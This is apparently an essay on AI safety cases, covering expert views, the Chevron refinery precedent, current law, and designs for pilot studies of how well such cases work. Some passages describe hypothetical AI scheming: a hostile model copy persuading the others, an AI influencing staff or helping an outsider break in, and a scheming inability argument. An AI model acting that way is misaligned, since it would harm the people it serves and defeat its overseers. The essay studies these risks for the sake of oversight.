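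Joshua Clymer, who led the 2024 paper that set out the main types of AI safety argument, is more optimistic about some risks. He thinks companies could already provide high assurance that their models won't help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Skilled testers have spent thousands of hours trying to get around the safeguards, and companies can watch black markets for new ways around them. For AI far more capable than humans, he doesn't expect high assurance for at least five years, but he thinks careful research could make developers more than 90% confident.

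His argument for that figure relies on researchers first establishing that one AI is trustworthy on a limited range of tasks, including building and checking a more capable successor. That successor would then build and check the next system, and so on. Clymer accepts that this would provide less assurance than the danger warrants. Every later step would also depend on the researchers having judged the first system correctly.

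A lower bar would be easier to meet. Greenblatt agrees that it is more feasible to argue that the risk is below 5% than that it is below 0.25%, although he thinks the 5% argument would probably need the same level of security.

His pessimism also gives governments no reason to drop the condition. If no company can show that the risk is acceptably low, a government could reasonably conclude that no company should build the system yet. But the condition would have to bind every leading developer, or it would mainly hold back the careful ones. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra without being legally required to, but delaying one model is a far smaller sacrifice than pausing for years.

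If the law makes release depend on a reviewer accepting the safety case, the author of the case will aim to get it accepted, and a lenient reviewer then gives a dangerous system an official approval it would otherwise have lacked. A strict and slow reviewer can delay urgent repairs, as happened with cladding on English high-rises. Any such law should therefore let developers fix a faulty safeguard first and update the safety case afterwards.

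### One input among several

Managers who are considering a release also have test results, incident records and security reviews. It can help to keep this evidence separate from the safety case, as METR did when it accepted Anthropic's risk rating for automated research despite finding the argument for it inadequate. Strictly requiring an adequate safety case would have made the decision depend on the quality of the document. When the safety case is one input among several, a bad argument leads to more questions, and the answers may be reassuring.

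Much of the benefit of a safety case may come from writing it. Clymer expects safety cases to help mainly by making researchers think more clearly, and gives an example from his own work. A model might have a fault too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear among millions of uses. If one copy turned hostile, it might persuade the others to do the same. Trying to argue that this couldn't happen led him to propose using a varied group of models that are unlikely to share the same faults.

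Greenblatt expects the opposite, that researchers asked to argue for a model's safety will reason worse about it. This is Leveson's objection applied to AI, and nobody has tested it there either. Greenblatt and Clymer could both be right about different authors. Clymer was thinking about future systems, with no product to defend, whereas an employee writing in the week before a launch has a strong reason to find the model safe. A company can reduce the problem by asking the author to estimate the risk rather than argue that it is low.

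A safety case can play this role only if it could change the decision. Managers who already want to release a model can cite a favourable case and dismiss an unfavourable one as just one of many considerations. Greenblatt worries about tests that would support a safety case if they went well but would not change what anyone does if they went badly. Such tests have little value for the decision, even if researchers run them well.

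Managers can guard against this by writing down beforehand which results would delay the release. For M, they might set the rule that the release will wait if untrained people solve more than 6 of the 20 practice tasks. They should publish both the rule and what they did. If outsiders see several releases go ahead despite bad results, they will know that the safety case did not really inform the decisions.

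### A published document for scrutiny

In older industries, companies write safety cases for a regulator and usually don't publish them in full. Frontier AI developers have started publishing theirs, but no regulator can reject them, so finding their flaws depends more on outside critics.

Clymer and Greenblatt both prefer risk reports to safety cases as a way to make companies more transparent in the near term. Greenblatt doesn't expect companies to produce strong safety cases, so he thinks asking for them is unproductive. He would also rather see companies share evidence than argue for a conclusion, because researchers disagree so much about the risks. Clymer adds the political reason that many Americans associate safety cases with European regulation, hundreds of pages and slow reviews, so he would avoid the term in the United States.

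The best published document would give the full argument and admit where it is weak, whatever its title. A report that is free to conclude "we don't know" is easier to write honestly, but evidence without reasoning is hard to criticise. Outside reviewers could challenge DeepMind's premise about stealth only because the company had stated it.

Publishing a safety case is not enough if outsiders lack the time or access to check it, as the reviews of DeepMind and Anthropic showed. Criticism can also come too late, after the model is on sale. And companies that publish precise claims attract more criticism than those that publish vague ones or none. A law requiring every leading developer to publish would remove that disadvantage, so this role is better suited to legislation than to voluntary promises.

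### No special role

Fixed rules are easier to enforce, cheaper to follow and easier for the public to understand than safety cases. An inspector can quickly check whether a company kept its logs or reported an incident on time, while judging a long argument can take months.

Rules could probably have prevented some recent harm, such as the break-ins that followed Anthropic's configuration error. A rule could have required a second person to confirm that a supposedly isolated test environment was offline. This check would have taken little effort and would have had a good chance of catching the error.

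Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, thinks his field pays too much attention to situations in which companies or governments will accept costly and inconvenient safety measures. When they won't, researchers may do more good by developing safeguards cheap enough for a hurried company to adopt. A specialist who works on AI safety cases disagrees, and thinks developers should have to argue that a model is safe precisely because they want to release it.

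Relying on rules and tests assumes that someone knows which ones are needed. People know this for a disconnected test environment, but mostly not for the ways a more capable model might cause a catastrophe. Prescriptive rules lost favour in older industries after accidents that the rule-makers had not foreseen.

A testing rule also relies on an argument, even if nobody writes it down. Suppose a regulator bans the release of any model that helps untrained people solve more than 6 of the 20 practice tasks. That rule makes sense only if the tasks resemble real break-ins and cover the important ways in. M's safety case relies on the same assumptions. The regulator now has to defend them, and the rule would still not stop an intruder with a stolen password.

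### The debate after the Chevron refinery fire

On 6 August 2012 a corroded pipe ruptured at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. A cloud of vapour engulfed 19 workers and then ignited. They all escaped without serious burns, but more than 15,000 people sought medical treatment. Over the previous decade, Chevron's managers had received at least six warnings that such pipes needed inspection.

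The US Chemical Safety Board, a small federal agency that can make recommendations but can't regulate, investigated the 2012 pipe rupture and fire at Chevron's Bay Area refinery. Its staff drafted a report urging California to replace its "patchwork" of refinery rules with a safety case regime (*In Wake of Chevron 2012 Pipe Rupture and Fire in Bay Area*, 2013). Companies would have to convince an expert regulator that they had controlled their major hazards before they could operate.

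The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Public Meeting* (2014) is the transcript of a public discussion of the draft by the board's three members on 15 January 2014. Rafael Moure-Eraso, the chairman, argued that the existing system was failing. The board had counted 125 significant safety incidents at American refineries in 2012, and an insurer had found that losses from refinery accidents were almost three times as high in the United States as in the European Union. These figures are good evidence of a problem, but they don't show that safety cases would solve it, since refineries in the two places may differ in age, maintenance and other ways.

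Beth Rosenberg said that safety cases had improved safety on British offshore platforms but not at onshore plants, though the record described earlier doesn't fully support even the offshore claim. She quoted a comment from Leveson that the available evidence showed "no superior protection" against this kind of accident. Her main concern was the balance of power between companies, regulators and workers. A safety case regime relies on them to keep one another in check, and she feared that in the United States it would reproduce the existing combination of strong companies, weak regulators and weak unions. It would also take years to train the regulators. In the meantime, she wanted more inspectors and a law that made companies fix serious hazards even while they appealed against a citation.

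Mark Griffon asked the staff what the data showed for refineries. Don Holmstrom, who led the board's western office, replied that oil and gas leaks had fallen significantly offshore in both Norway and the United Kingdom. Onshore, Norway had only preliminary, unpublished figures, which looked favourable, and British plants would not report theirs to the regulator until about 2015. Holmstrom pointed out that platforms and refineries use much of the same equipment, such as valves and pressure vessels. That is a reason to expect similar results, but it doesn't replace data from refineries.

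Griffon also observed that Chevron's managers had dismissed their own experts' warnings, a failure that seemed to him unrelated to the type of regulation. But he found safety cases appealing and wanted a report he could vote for. He proposed postponing the decision for up to 120 days while a panel of experts assessed how well safety cases had worked at refineries. The panel would also examine how regulators enforced them and whether workers who took part had suffered retaliation. Rosenberg supported him, and the motion passed two to one. The headline of a local newspaper report, Rogers (2014), in *Richmond*, said the board had rejected the recommendations, but it had only postponed its decision.

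The panel never met. Rosenberg writes in *Seventeen Months on the Chemical Safety Board*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that senior staff called the panel too complicated, because federal law would have required open meetings, and called a National Academy of Sciences study too expensive. She describes the draft report as advocacy that left out the disadvantages of safety cases. Her account is one side of a bitter dispute, and she resigned a few months after the meeting. The board says that staff and members travelled to the UK to study its system, and that the staff then wrote a white paper.

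The U.S. Chemical Safety Board unanimously approved its final report on the Chevron refinery fire in November 2014. The board asked California to strengthen its existing rules, according to its announcement, *CSB Releases Board Approved Regulatory Report on Chevron Refinery Fire* (2014). The proposals included a specific target for reducing risk, checks on whether safeguards work, better-qualified inspectors, and a legal right for workers' representatives to stop unsafe work. The announcement never uses the term "safety case", but Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB releases final report on Chevron Richmond refinery fire* (2014) and Safety+Health's *CSB recommends stricter regulations for California refineries* both reported that the board still supported a safety case regime.

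The board had asked for several components of a safety case regime to be added to ordinary rules, whatever it called its proposals. Holmstrom had told the January meeting that this was possible. AI regulators who are undecided about safety cases could likewise require hazard analysis or outside review before deciding whether to adopt a full regime.

They can also learn from the missing panel. The staff had data from one industry and wanted to apply the method to another. Two of the board's three members asked for evidence that nobody had collected, and after the deadline passed, the board decided without the assessment it had voted for. A regulator that wants evidence about AI safety cases should fund the study and appoint the people to run it when it adopts the rule, because it may not do so later.

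### What law and policy require

Among the rules and agreements that affect frontier developers, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models comes closest to requiring an argued case. Under the code, published in July 2025, a company must write a report on each of its most advanced models before putting it on the European market, and send the report to the EU's AI Office. The report must explain in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions in which that reasoning would no longer hold. This covers much of what a safety case contains. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by following the code.

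California requires reports instead of safety cases. Under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. A summary can give the results without a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach but sets a shorter deadline for reporting serious incidents.

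The accord that six American technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers internal controls, external auditors and board oversight. It is voluntary and has no legal force. Audits of this kind are useful, but they usually check whether a company did what it promised, while a safety case reviewer has to judge whether that was enough. M's developer could pass an audit of its testing procedures even if it had never considered stolen passwords.

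None of these four arrangements requires a regulator to accept a safety case before release, whereas HSE must accept one before an offshore platform can operate. Under the European code, the company itself decides whether the risk is acceptable, although it has to explain why. OpenAI's November proposal would go further if governments adopted it, because developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems.

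### Matching the role to the risk

The role of a safety case should depend on how severe the harm could be, whether anyone could stop or reverse it in time, and how good the reviewers are. Good reviewers don't work for the developer, can see the raw records and can refuse approval. They should also have shown, in tests with deliberately planted flaws, that they find most of the serious errors in a safety case.

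| Possible harm | If review is weak or untested | If review is good |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | No special role; rely on rules, tests and incident reports | The same |
| Severe, but people could stop or reverse it in time | One input, published, with release in stages | One input with substantial weight |
| Severe and irreversible | A condition, but passing is not enough for a wide release | A condition; passing can support release alongside tests and safeguards |

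No AI reviewers are known to have passed such a test, so decision-makers should use the middle column for now.

The bottom row makes a safety case compulsory even when the reviewers are weak, because their refusals can be useful even if their passes are not. If reviewers accept half of all unacceptable systems, a pass is weak evidence of safety, but they still stop the other half. However, people may treat a pass as permission and relax other precautions. A regulator should therefore write the rule as "no release without an adequate safety case" and never as "release once the reviewer has accepted the safety case".

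If M could at worst help someone deface a website, its developer can skip the safety case and spend the time on testing. If M could help an amateur damage a waterworks, but the staff could detect an intruder and switch to manual control, a published safety case should be one input to the release decision, and the developer should start with a small group of customers. If nobody could stop the attack in time, the developer should need an adequate safety case before any release. Even with one, it should keep M away from the general public until better reviewers have examined the case or safeguards have made the harm much less likely.

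How a company releases a model can also move the model down a row. A developer that serves M from its own computers can withdraw it within hours, but one that publishes the weights cannot. A safety case may therefore be a condition for publishing a model's weights, but only one input to the decision to offer the same model through the company's servers.

Greenblatt's objection still applies to the bottom row. A single company under competitive pressure may not keep to a condition its rivals ignore, so governments would have to impose it on all leading developers. Until they do, a company that goes ahead without an adequate safety case should at least say so publicly, explain why it is proceeding, and name the step in the argument it could not support.

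## How to design a pilot study of AI safety cases

The obvious way to test safety cases is to count accidents with and without them, but frontier AI has far too few releases for that. Suppose that 1% of releases lead to some serious harm and that safety cases cut this to 0.5%. Researchers usually plan a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (its power) and a 5% chance of reporting an effect that doesn't exist. The standard formula for comparing two rates is

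number per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.01 and 0.005, the study needs about 4,700 releases in each group. If all developers together released 100 frontier models a year, it would take 94 years. For a rarer harm, with a fall from 0.1% to 0.05%, it would need about 47,000 releases per group.

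### What to measure instead

A pilot therefore has to measure intermediate outcomes. Five of them are practical, and each can mislead in its own way.

| Outcome | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | Share of known flaws that reviewers report | Reviewers who object to everything score well |
| Designs or decisions changed | Record the planned design and decision before the review, then compare | Edits to the document look like changes to the system |
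| Agreement between reviewers | Separate verdicts on the same cases | Reviewers who pass nearly everything agree nearly always |
| Accuracy of stated predictions | Probabilities written down before release, scored afterwards | Authors predict only what they are sure of |
| Cost | Hours spent by authors, reviewers and the staff who answer questions, plus days of delay | The count leaves out the testing that those hours displaced |

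Of these measures, changes to designs and decisions are the closest to safety. The difference between changing a system and editing a document matters because METR's first review of Anthropic led mostly to edits. Agreement between reviewers is the easiest measure to overrate, because two reviewers who each pass 90% of cases independently and at random will still agree on 82% of them.

### Rival accounts of how safety cases work

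A developer cannot learn what to copy from a pilot that only finds a difference between two groups. Habli and colleagues want researchers to test explanations of how safety cases affect people's behaviour, as well as claims that using them raises or lowers some outcome. They think it pointless to test whether safety cases have any effect, since their cost alone is an effect. They propose comparing rival explanations, including some unfavourable to safety cases, and starting with the ones that matter most to practitioners' support for the method.

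They do this with a logic model, a diagram that social scientists use to set out each step by which an activity is supposed to produce a result. In their example, an aircraft software team writes a safety case in a graphical notation, keeps a detailed log of hazards, or produces the documents required by DO-178C, a standard for airborne software. Each of these is supposed to help engineers understand and control the ways software failures contribute to hazards, which researchers would check with surveys, interviews and observation. The last step is a fall in safety events caused by software over five years of operation, which researchers would look for in safety reports.

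The diagram also lists circumstances that could change the result, such as how novel the system is and how independent the safety staff are. Habli and colleagues suggest that a more rigorous argument might make little difference for the wheel brakes of a piloted airliner, but might reduce safety events for software that steers an unmanned aircraft on the ground. Even for that software, too much rigour could backfire if formal mathematics made the argument harder to discuss. They did not carry out the study, which they expected to be expensive.

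A developer could draw the same diagram for M, the invented model in the water-works example. Writing a safety case should lead the team to notice more ways into the water works and then block more of them, which should reduce break-ins. A pilot can test the first two steps within months. If the team notices nothing new, researchers have no reason to wait years for the break-in figures.

A pilot can draw testable claims from *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases* (Graydon, 2020), which builds on the review by Rinehart and colleagues. Its template for a hypothesis is that a certain form of argument gives a certain person more or better value of some kind than an alternative does. For a frontier AI model, one version would be that a safety case helps an outside reviewer find more flaws than a system card containing the same evidence. Researchers who use this template have to name the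 alternative, which much writing in favour of safety cases leaves out.

Habli and colleagues object that the template omits the type of system and its setting, and that Graydon's many small claims do not fit together into one explanation. Both objections seem fair, but a pilot can meet the first by adding a clause about the setting. The second matters less here because a pilot can test only a few claims.

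People struggle to write assurance cases, and in a talk Bloomfield (2025) distinguishes three possibilities: their cases are good because of the struggle, good despite it, or still poor. AI has made it urgent to find out which is true. Having a language model write the case would remove most of the benefit if the struggle is what teaches engineers about their system, but it would be an improvement if the struggle is only an obstacle.

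These ideas, together with Leveson's objection, suggest four accounts that a pilot could compare. More than one may be true.

| Account | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the case teaches developers about their system | Teams change more designs while writing, and fewer when an AI model drafts the case | AI-drafted cases lead to just as many changes |
| An explicit argument helps reviewers | Reviewers find more flaws in a structured case, whoever wrote it | They find the same share in an ordinary report |
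| The hazard analysis does most of the work | A list of hazards that costs as much leads to as many changes | The full safety case leads to clearly more |
| A safety case mainly reassures people | Readers grow more confident and pass more unacceptable systems | Readers pass fewer of them |

### The August 2026 trial of decision-makers' understanding

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe a recent trial concerning the person who has to act on a safety case. They worry that a safety case no longer proves that anyone understands the system, because people now work faster and AI can write documents that merely look coherent. Their method covers four things a decision-maker should understand: the argument for safety, the system in its setting, the decision, and why the company framed the decision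 that way.

The safety experts first write down why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. In a personal statement, the decision-maker then claims that their own understanding is sufficient, lists what they do not understand, and explains whether each gap matters. Tests are supposed to support the statement. For example, the decision-maker might have to defend the safety case without help from AI, or respond to plausible AI-generated text that contains a logical error.

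A team of four tried the method over 12 weeks, supported by a research leader and by Bloomfield, who had developed it. The main scenario was a role-play about RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots share a workspace with people. Its chief executive wants to write product code with an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5. The team hoped to build on DeepMind's scheming inability case but found defeaters it could not answer. The team narrowed the proposal from general use to use by the product development team, added safeguards, and finally replaced the decision to deploy with one to invest in better controls and evidence.

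Advice from a British security agency on dangerous insiders also revealed gaps in RobotCorp's safety case, which did not cover the possibility that an AI might influence employees or help an outsider get into the company's systems.

In the second scenario, a lighter exercise, the team sketched how the method would apply to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They chose it because much of the argument is uncertain and the stakes are high.

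Barrett and colleagues conclude that the method could be applied and was "generative", meaning that checking their understanding led the team to change the decision, the system and the argument. Team members also found gaps in their own understanding when they drafted the personal statements, even though they had helped write the analysis. This fits the account in which people learn by writing. But RobotCorp had no product to ship and no deadline, and nobody on the team bore the consequences. There was also no second team working on the same problem without the method, and four people thinking about one problem for 12 weeks would probably have changed the plan anyway.

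The team devised tests of the decision-maker's understanding, but nobody took them, and a regulator would want to see that step more than any other. Without it, we don't know whether the tests can distinguish a manager who understands a safety case from one who has read the summary carefully. A cheap study could check this. Researchers could give the tests to ten people who had worked on a safety case and ten who had spent an hour with it, and have someone who didn't know which was which mark the answers. If the marker could not separate the groups, the tests would need replacing before any company relied on them.

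Other trials under way concern safeguards more than safety cases. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system, METR and Redwood Research found new vulnerabilities but had not verified the company's fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Apollo Research's four-month study inside OpenAI will produce evidence that could go into a safety case. Neither compares work done with and without a safety case, and no such comparison appears to be under way for frontier AI.

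### Seeded flaws, with and without a structured case

The first design tests whether an explicit argument helps reviewers. The experimenter prepares two documents about M with the same evidence and conclusion. One is a safety case with numbered claims and the reasoning between them, and the other is an ordinary report in continuous prose. Both contain the same five seeded flaws:

- The list of ways into the water works leaves out stolen passwords.
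- The testers used weaker prompts than customers already have.
- Three of the practice tasks had appeared in M's training data, according to an appendix.
- The summary covers all break-ins, but the evidence covers only break-ins "by technical means".
- M had further training after the tests.

Each reviewer receives one version at random, has a day to list its faults, and then decides whether M should pass. The person marking the lists does not know which version each reviewer saw.

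Suppose reviewers find 40% of the flaws in the ordinary report, and the experimenter wants to be able to detect a rise to 60%. The formula gives

7.84 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.2² = 7.84 × 0.48 ÷ 0.04 ≈ 94.1

or 95 judgements per group after rounding up. A judgement here is one reviewer finding or missing one flaw.

With five flaws per reviewer, 19 reviewers per group would supply 95 judgements, but these would not be independent, because a careful reviewer tends to find more of the flaws than a careless one. If the correlation between one reviewer's judgements is 0.1, the required number of judgements must be multiplied by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4. Each group then needs 133 judgements, or about 27 reviewers, for a total of 54.

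The sample size depends on both guesses. With a correlation of 0.3, the study would need about 42 reviewers per group. If the structured case raised the share only from 40% to 50%, the study would need about 108 per group. A first round with a dozen people would give a rough estimate of the correlation before anyone pays for the full study.

The experimenter should write perhaps 30 flaws to plant in the safety case and give each reviewer a random selection. A study with five flaws shows only how well people find those five, however many reviewers it has. The 33 common errors collected by Greenwell and colleagues would be a good source of flaws, and *LLMs as Judges* describes review criteria from the Goal Structuring Notation standard that could help to sort them. Some flaws break the link between a claim and its evidence, some make the wording incomplete or ambiguous, and others leave the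 argument too weak for its conclusion. A structured case may help reviewers find the first kind but not the last.

Some reviewers should also receive a version with no seeded flaws. Without it, the study would reward people who object to everything.

The experimenter also has to decide what counts as "the same information". If the safety case states that the list of ways in is complete and the report doesn't, its reviewers may do better because of that one sentence. A third group could read the report with the sentence added, which would separate the effect of stating assumptions explicitly from the effect of the layout.

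The same materials can give a first estimate of the false-pass rate. The experimenter writes 20 cases for clearly unacceptable systems, mixes them with cases for acceptable ones, and counts how many of the 20 the reviewers pass. If they pass none, the true false-pass rate could still be as high as about 14%, the upper 95% confidence bound. Reviewers with a false-pass rate of r would reject all 20 with probability (1 − r)²⁰, which falls to 5% when r is about 14%. Bringing the bound below 5% would take 59 unacceptable cases without a false pass, and below 1% would take 299.

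Even an upper bound of 14% on the false-pass rate would be useful. In the earlier example, where 80% of systems were acceptable before review, a pass would raise confidence to about 0.96 if the false-pass rate were 14%, compared with 0.88 if it were 50%. But the bound applies only to flaws like the seeded ones. Developers also make mistakes that no experimenter has thought of, and those may be harder to find.

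### Two teams reviewing the same case

Reviewing a safety case with seeded flaws shows how many known errors people find. Two teams can estimate how many unknown errors a real safety case contains by reviewing it independently and then comparing the errors they found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking and releasing some, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

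If one team finds 12 faults and the other finds 10, with six in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about four remain. With only two in common, the estimate is 60, of which the teams have found 20, so the developer should distrust both reviews.

The estimate assumes that all faults are equally easy to find. If both teams spot the obvious ones and miss the subtle ones, their lists will overlap a lot and the estimate will be too low, so it is best read as a minimum. Before the faults are counted, someone outside both teams should decide which reported faults are real and which entries on the two lists describe the same fault.

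The DeepMind review took about four person-months, so two reviews of that size for each of 20 safety cases would take about 160 person-months. It would take less work to have pairs of reviewers spend a week on each case, which is enough to measure how often they reach the same verdict. The pilot could also order two full reviews of one or two important cases.

If only one team uses each method or level of access, a difference in results could just as easily come from who was on the team. Comparing reviewers who see the developer's records with reviewers who see only the published case would need several teams of each kind, with access to the records assigned at random.

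### A safety case against a risk report of equal cost

To test whether writing a safety case does more good than other uses of the same staff time, a developer could give each team a fixed number of hours. Half the teams would write a safety case. The others would write an ordinary risk report, which is shorter, and spend the hours they save on more testing. Every team would record its planned design and safeguards before starting, and researchers would later count the projects in which those plans changed.

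Frontier releases are too rare for this comparison. If a risk report led to a real change in 30% of projects and a safety case in 60%, detecting the difference would take about 40 projects per group, or 16 years for a company with five releases a year. Research jobs are far more numerous, and OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. A company with hundreds of such jobs could finish the study in months. Each job also needs only one document, so no system has to be assured twice.

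People who have learned to write safety cases may apply the same thinking when they write risk reports, so it is better to assign whole teams to one format than to assign each job separately. If each team handles ten jobs and the correlation between results within a team is 0.1, the number of jobs needed rises to about 76 per group, or eight teams.

OpenAI would have to exempt half of the jobs from its own rule. It could limit the trial to low-risk jobs and apply the same sandboxing and monitoring to both groups. To avoid exemptions, it could instead compare its usual safety case with a more thorough one, which would answer a narrower but still useful question.

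Counting changes won't explain why they happened, so researchers should also sit in on some of the work and interview the staff, as the hospital evaluation did. Habli and colleagues regard case studies in a real industrial setting as more feasible than experiments and sometimes more informative about circumstances. Their example is a study finding that when a safety case's authors notice contradictions, the engineers change their minds only if they respect the authors.

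The same trial can also test readers. Managers who have read one of the two documents could take the tests from the RobotCorp exercise that have not yet been tried. For instance, they could explain what would happen to the argument if one piece of evidence turned out to be wrong.

### Predictions registered before release

A safety case that rates a risk as "very low" cannot be scored, but it usually implies things about the coming months that can be. In this design, the developer writes those down with probabilities before release and deposits them with an outside body. For M, it might register the following:

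- Outside testers with 100 hours will not get untrained people to solve more than 6 of the 20 practice tasks (90%).
- A search of 10,000 randomly chosen conversations will find no usable help with breaking into industrial control systems (95%).
- Nobody will have to correct the safety case before it expires (70%).

Researchers can score a prediction by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A 90% prediction that comes true scores 0.01, and one that fails scores 0.81. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Researchers can also check how often predictions made with the same confidence come true. If a developer makes 40 predictions at 90%, about 36 should come true. If only 30 do, chance is a poor explanation, provided the predictions don't all depend on the same assumption.

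More interestingly, researchers could ask some staff to make the same predictions after reading the safety case and others after reading only the test results. If the first group does no better, they have learned little from the argument about how the model will behave. Barrett and colleagues suspect that the ability to predict will be an especially important part of a decision-maker's understanding, and this comparison would measure it directly.

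The design has two weaknesses. First, an event that nobody notices in time, like Anthropic's January incident, counts as a successful prediction. The developer therefore has to commit in advance to how hard it will search, and someone else should check that it did. Second, accurate predictions about minor events are only weak reassurance about catastrophes, although repeated errors give people reason to doubt the developer's judgement on major events.

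### What could spoil the results

Developers will prefer to share their best work. If a company has 30 safety cases and offers researchers the 10 that its own reviewers liked most, the study will overrate the other 20. The company should give the researchers a complete list, including cases that reviewers rejected or authors abandoned, and let them choose from it at random. If the company can't release a chosen case, the researchers should report that it was withheld.

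Reviewers who know they are in an experiment will probably try harder than usual. They may also look harder because they expect seeded flaws, whereas in normal work they might see several sound cases in a row. One remedy is to ask reviewers for general consent at the start of the year, then add a few cases with seeded flaws to their usual work without saying which ones. A named person must keep a list of the seeded flaws and remove those flaws before anyone makes a real decision, or the study could cause an unsafe release.

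The author may use a language model to draft the case, the reviewer to find faults, and the experimenter to invent the flaws. If all three use similar models, the study could measure how well a model recognises patterns in its own output. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers have paid limited attention to bias and explainability in automated evaluation, which matter most when a language model wrote some or all of the case.

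Banning AI would make the study unrealistic. Instead, the study should record who used it and for what, and randomly assign some teams to write their own first draft and others to start from a model's. This would also answer Bloomfield's question about struggle. Every team should have to defend its case in person without assistance.

Finally, the models will change before the results arrive. The RobotCorp team assumed a Gemini 2.5 agent, but by October 2026 British testers were working on Gemini 4 Argon. A finding that reviewers miss 60% of flaws should stay valid longer than one about a particular model, because people's reading habits change more slowly. Better AI assistance could still make it out of date. Researchers should therefore focus on authors, reviewers and documents, choose outcomes they can measure within weeks, and repeat a small part of the study each year.

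### Who could run and pay for each study

| Design | Who could run it | Who could pay | What developers must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded flaws | A university or the AI Security Institute | A public research funder or a charity | Nothing, if the cases are invented or already public |
| Two teams, one case | Two independent evaluators, with a university comparing their lists | A government, or a fund that several developers pay into | The same records for both teams |
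| Safety case or risk report | A developer, with outside researchers who assign the teams and count the changes | The developer for its staff, an outside funder for the researchers | Permission to vary its procedures |
| Registered predictions | An outside body that stores and scores the predictions | The developer, with a small public grant for the scoring | Incident records and a promise to search them |

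The seeded-flaw study is the best place to start because no developer can block it. Its 54 reviewers would each need a day, which would cost about £43,000 at an assumed £800 a day. That is less than England's building regulator spends on two certificate decisions. Preparing realistic documents would probably cost more than the reviewers' time.

The UK's AI Security Institute is a natural host, since it has worked on safety cases since 2024. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offers to help developers establish best practice but does not seek to mandate requirements, so it could invite companies to join a trial but not compel them. Its access to models depends on voluntary agreements and is less secure than a long study would need. The White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review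 was complete, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The minister said in October that the institute was testing the latest generation, but he was careful not to call the arrangement permanent.

OpenAI is the most obvious candidate for the two designs that take place inside a company. Its existing safety reviews would give researchers fixed points at which to record plans, predictions and changes. The company should not analyse its own results, and before the trial begins it should give up any right to block publication.

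The funder should also require publication whatever the outcome. Otherwise a trial can go unreported, as the ones planned for Greenwell and colleagues' checklist seem to have. The funder could withhold the last instalment of the grant until the full data are public, including any seeded flaws that every reviewer missed.
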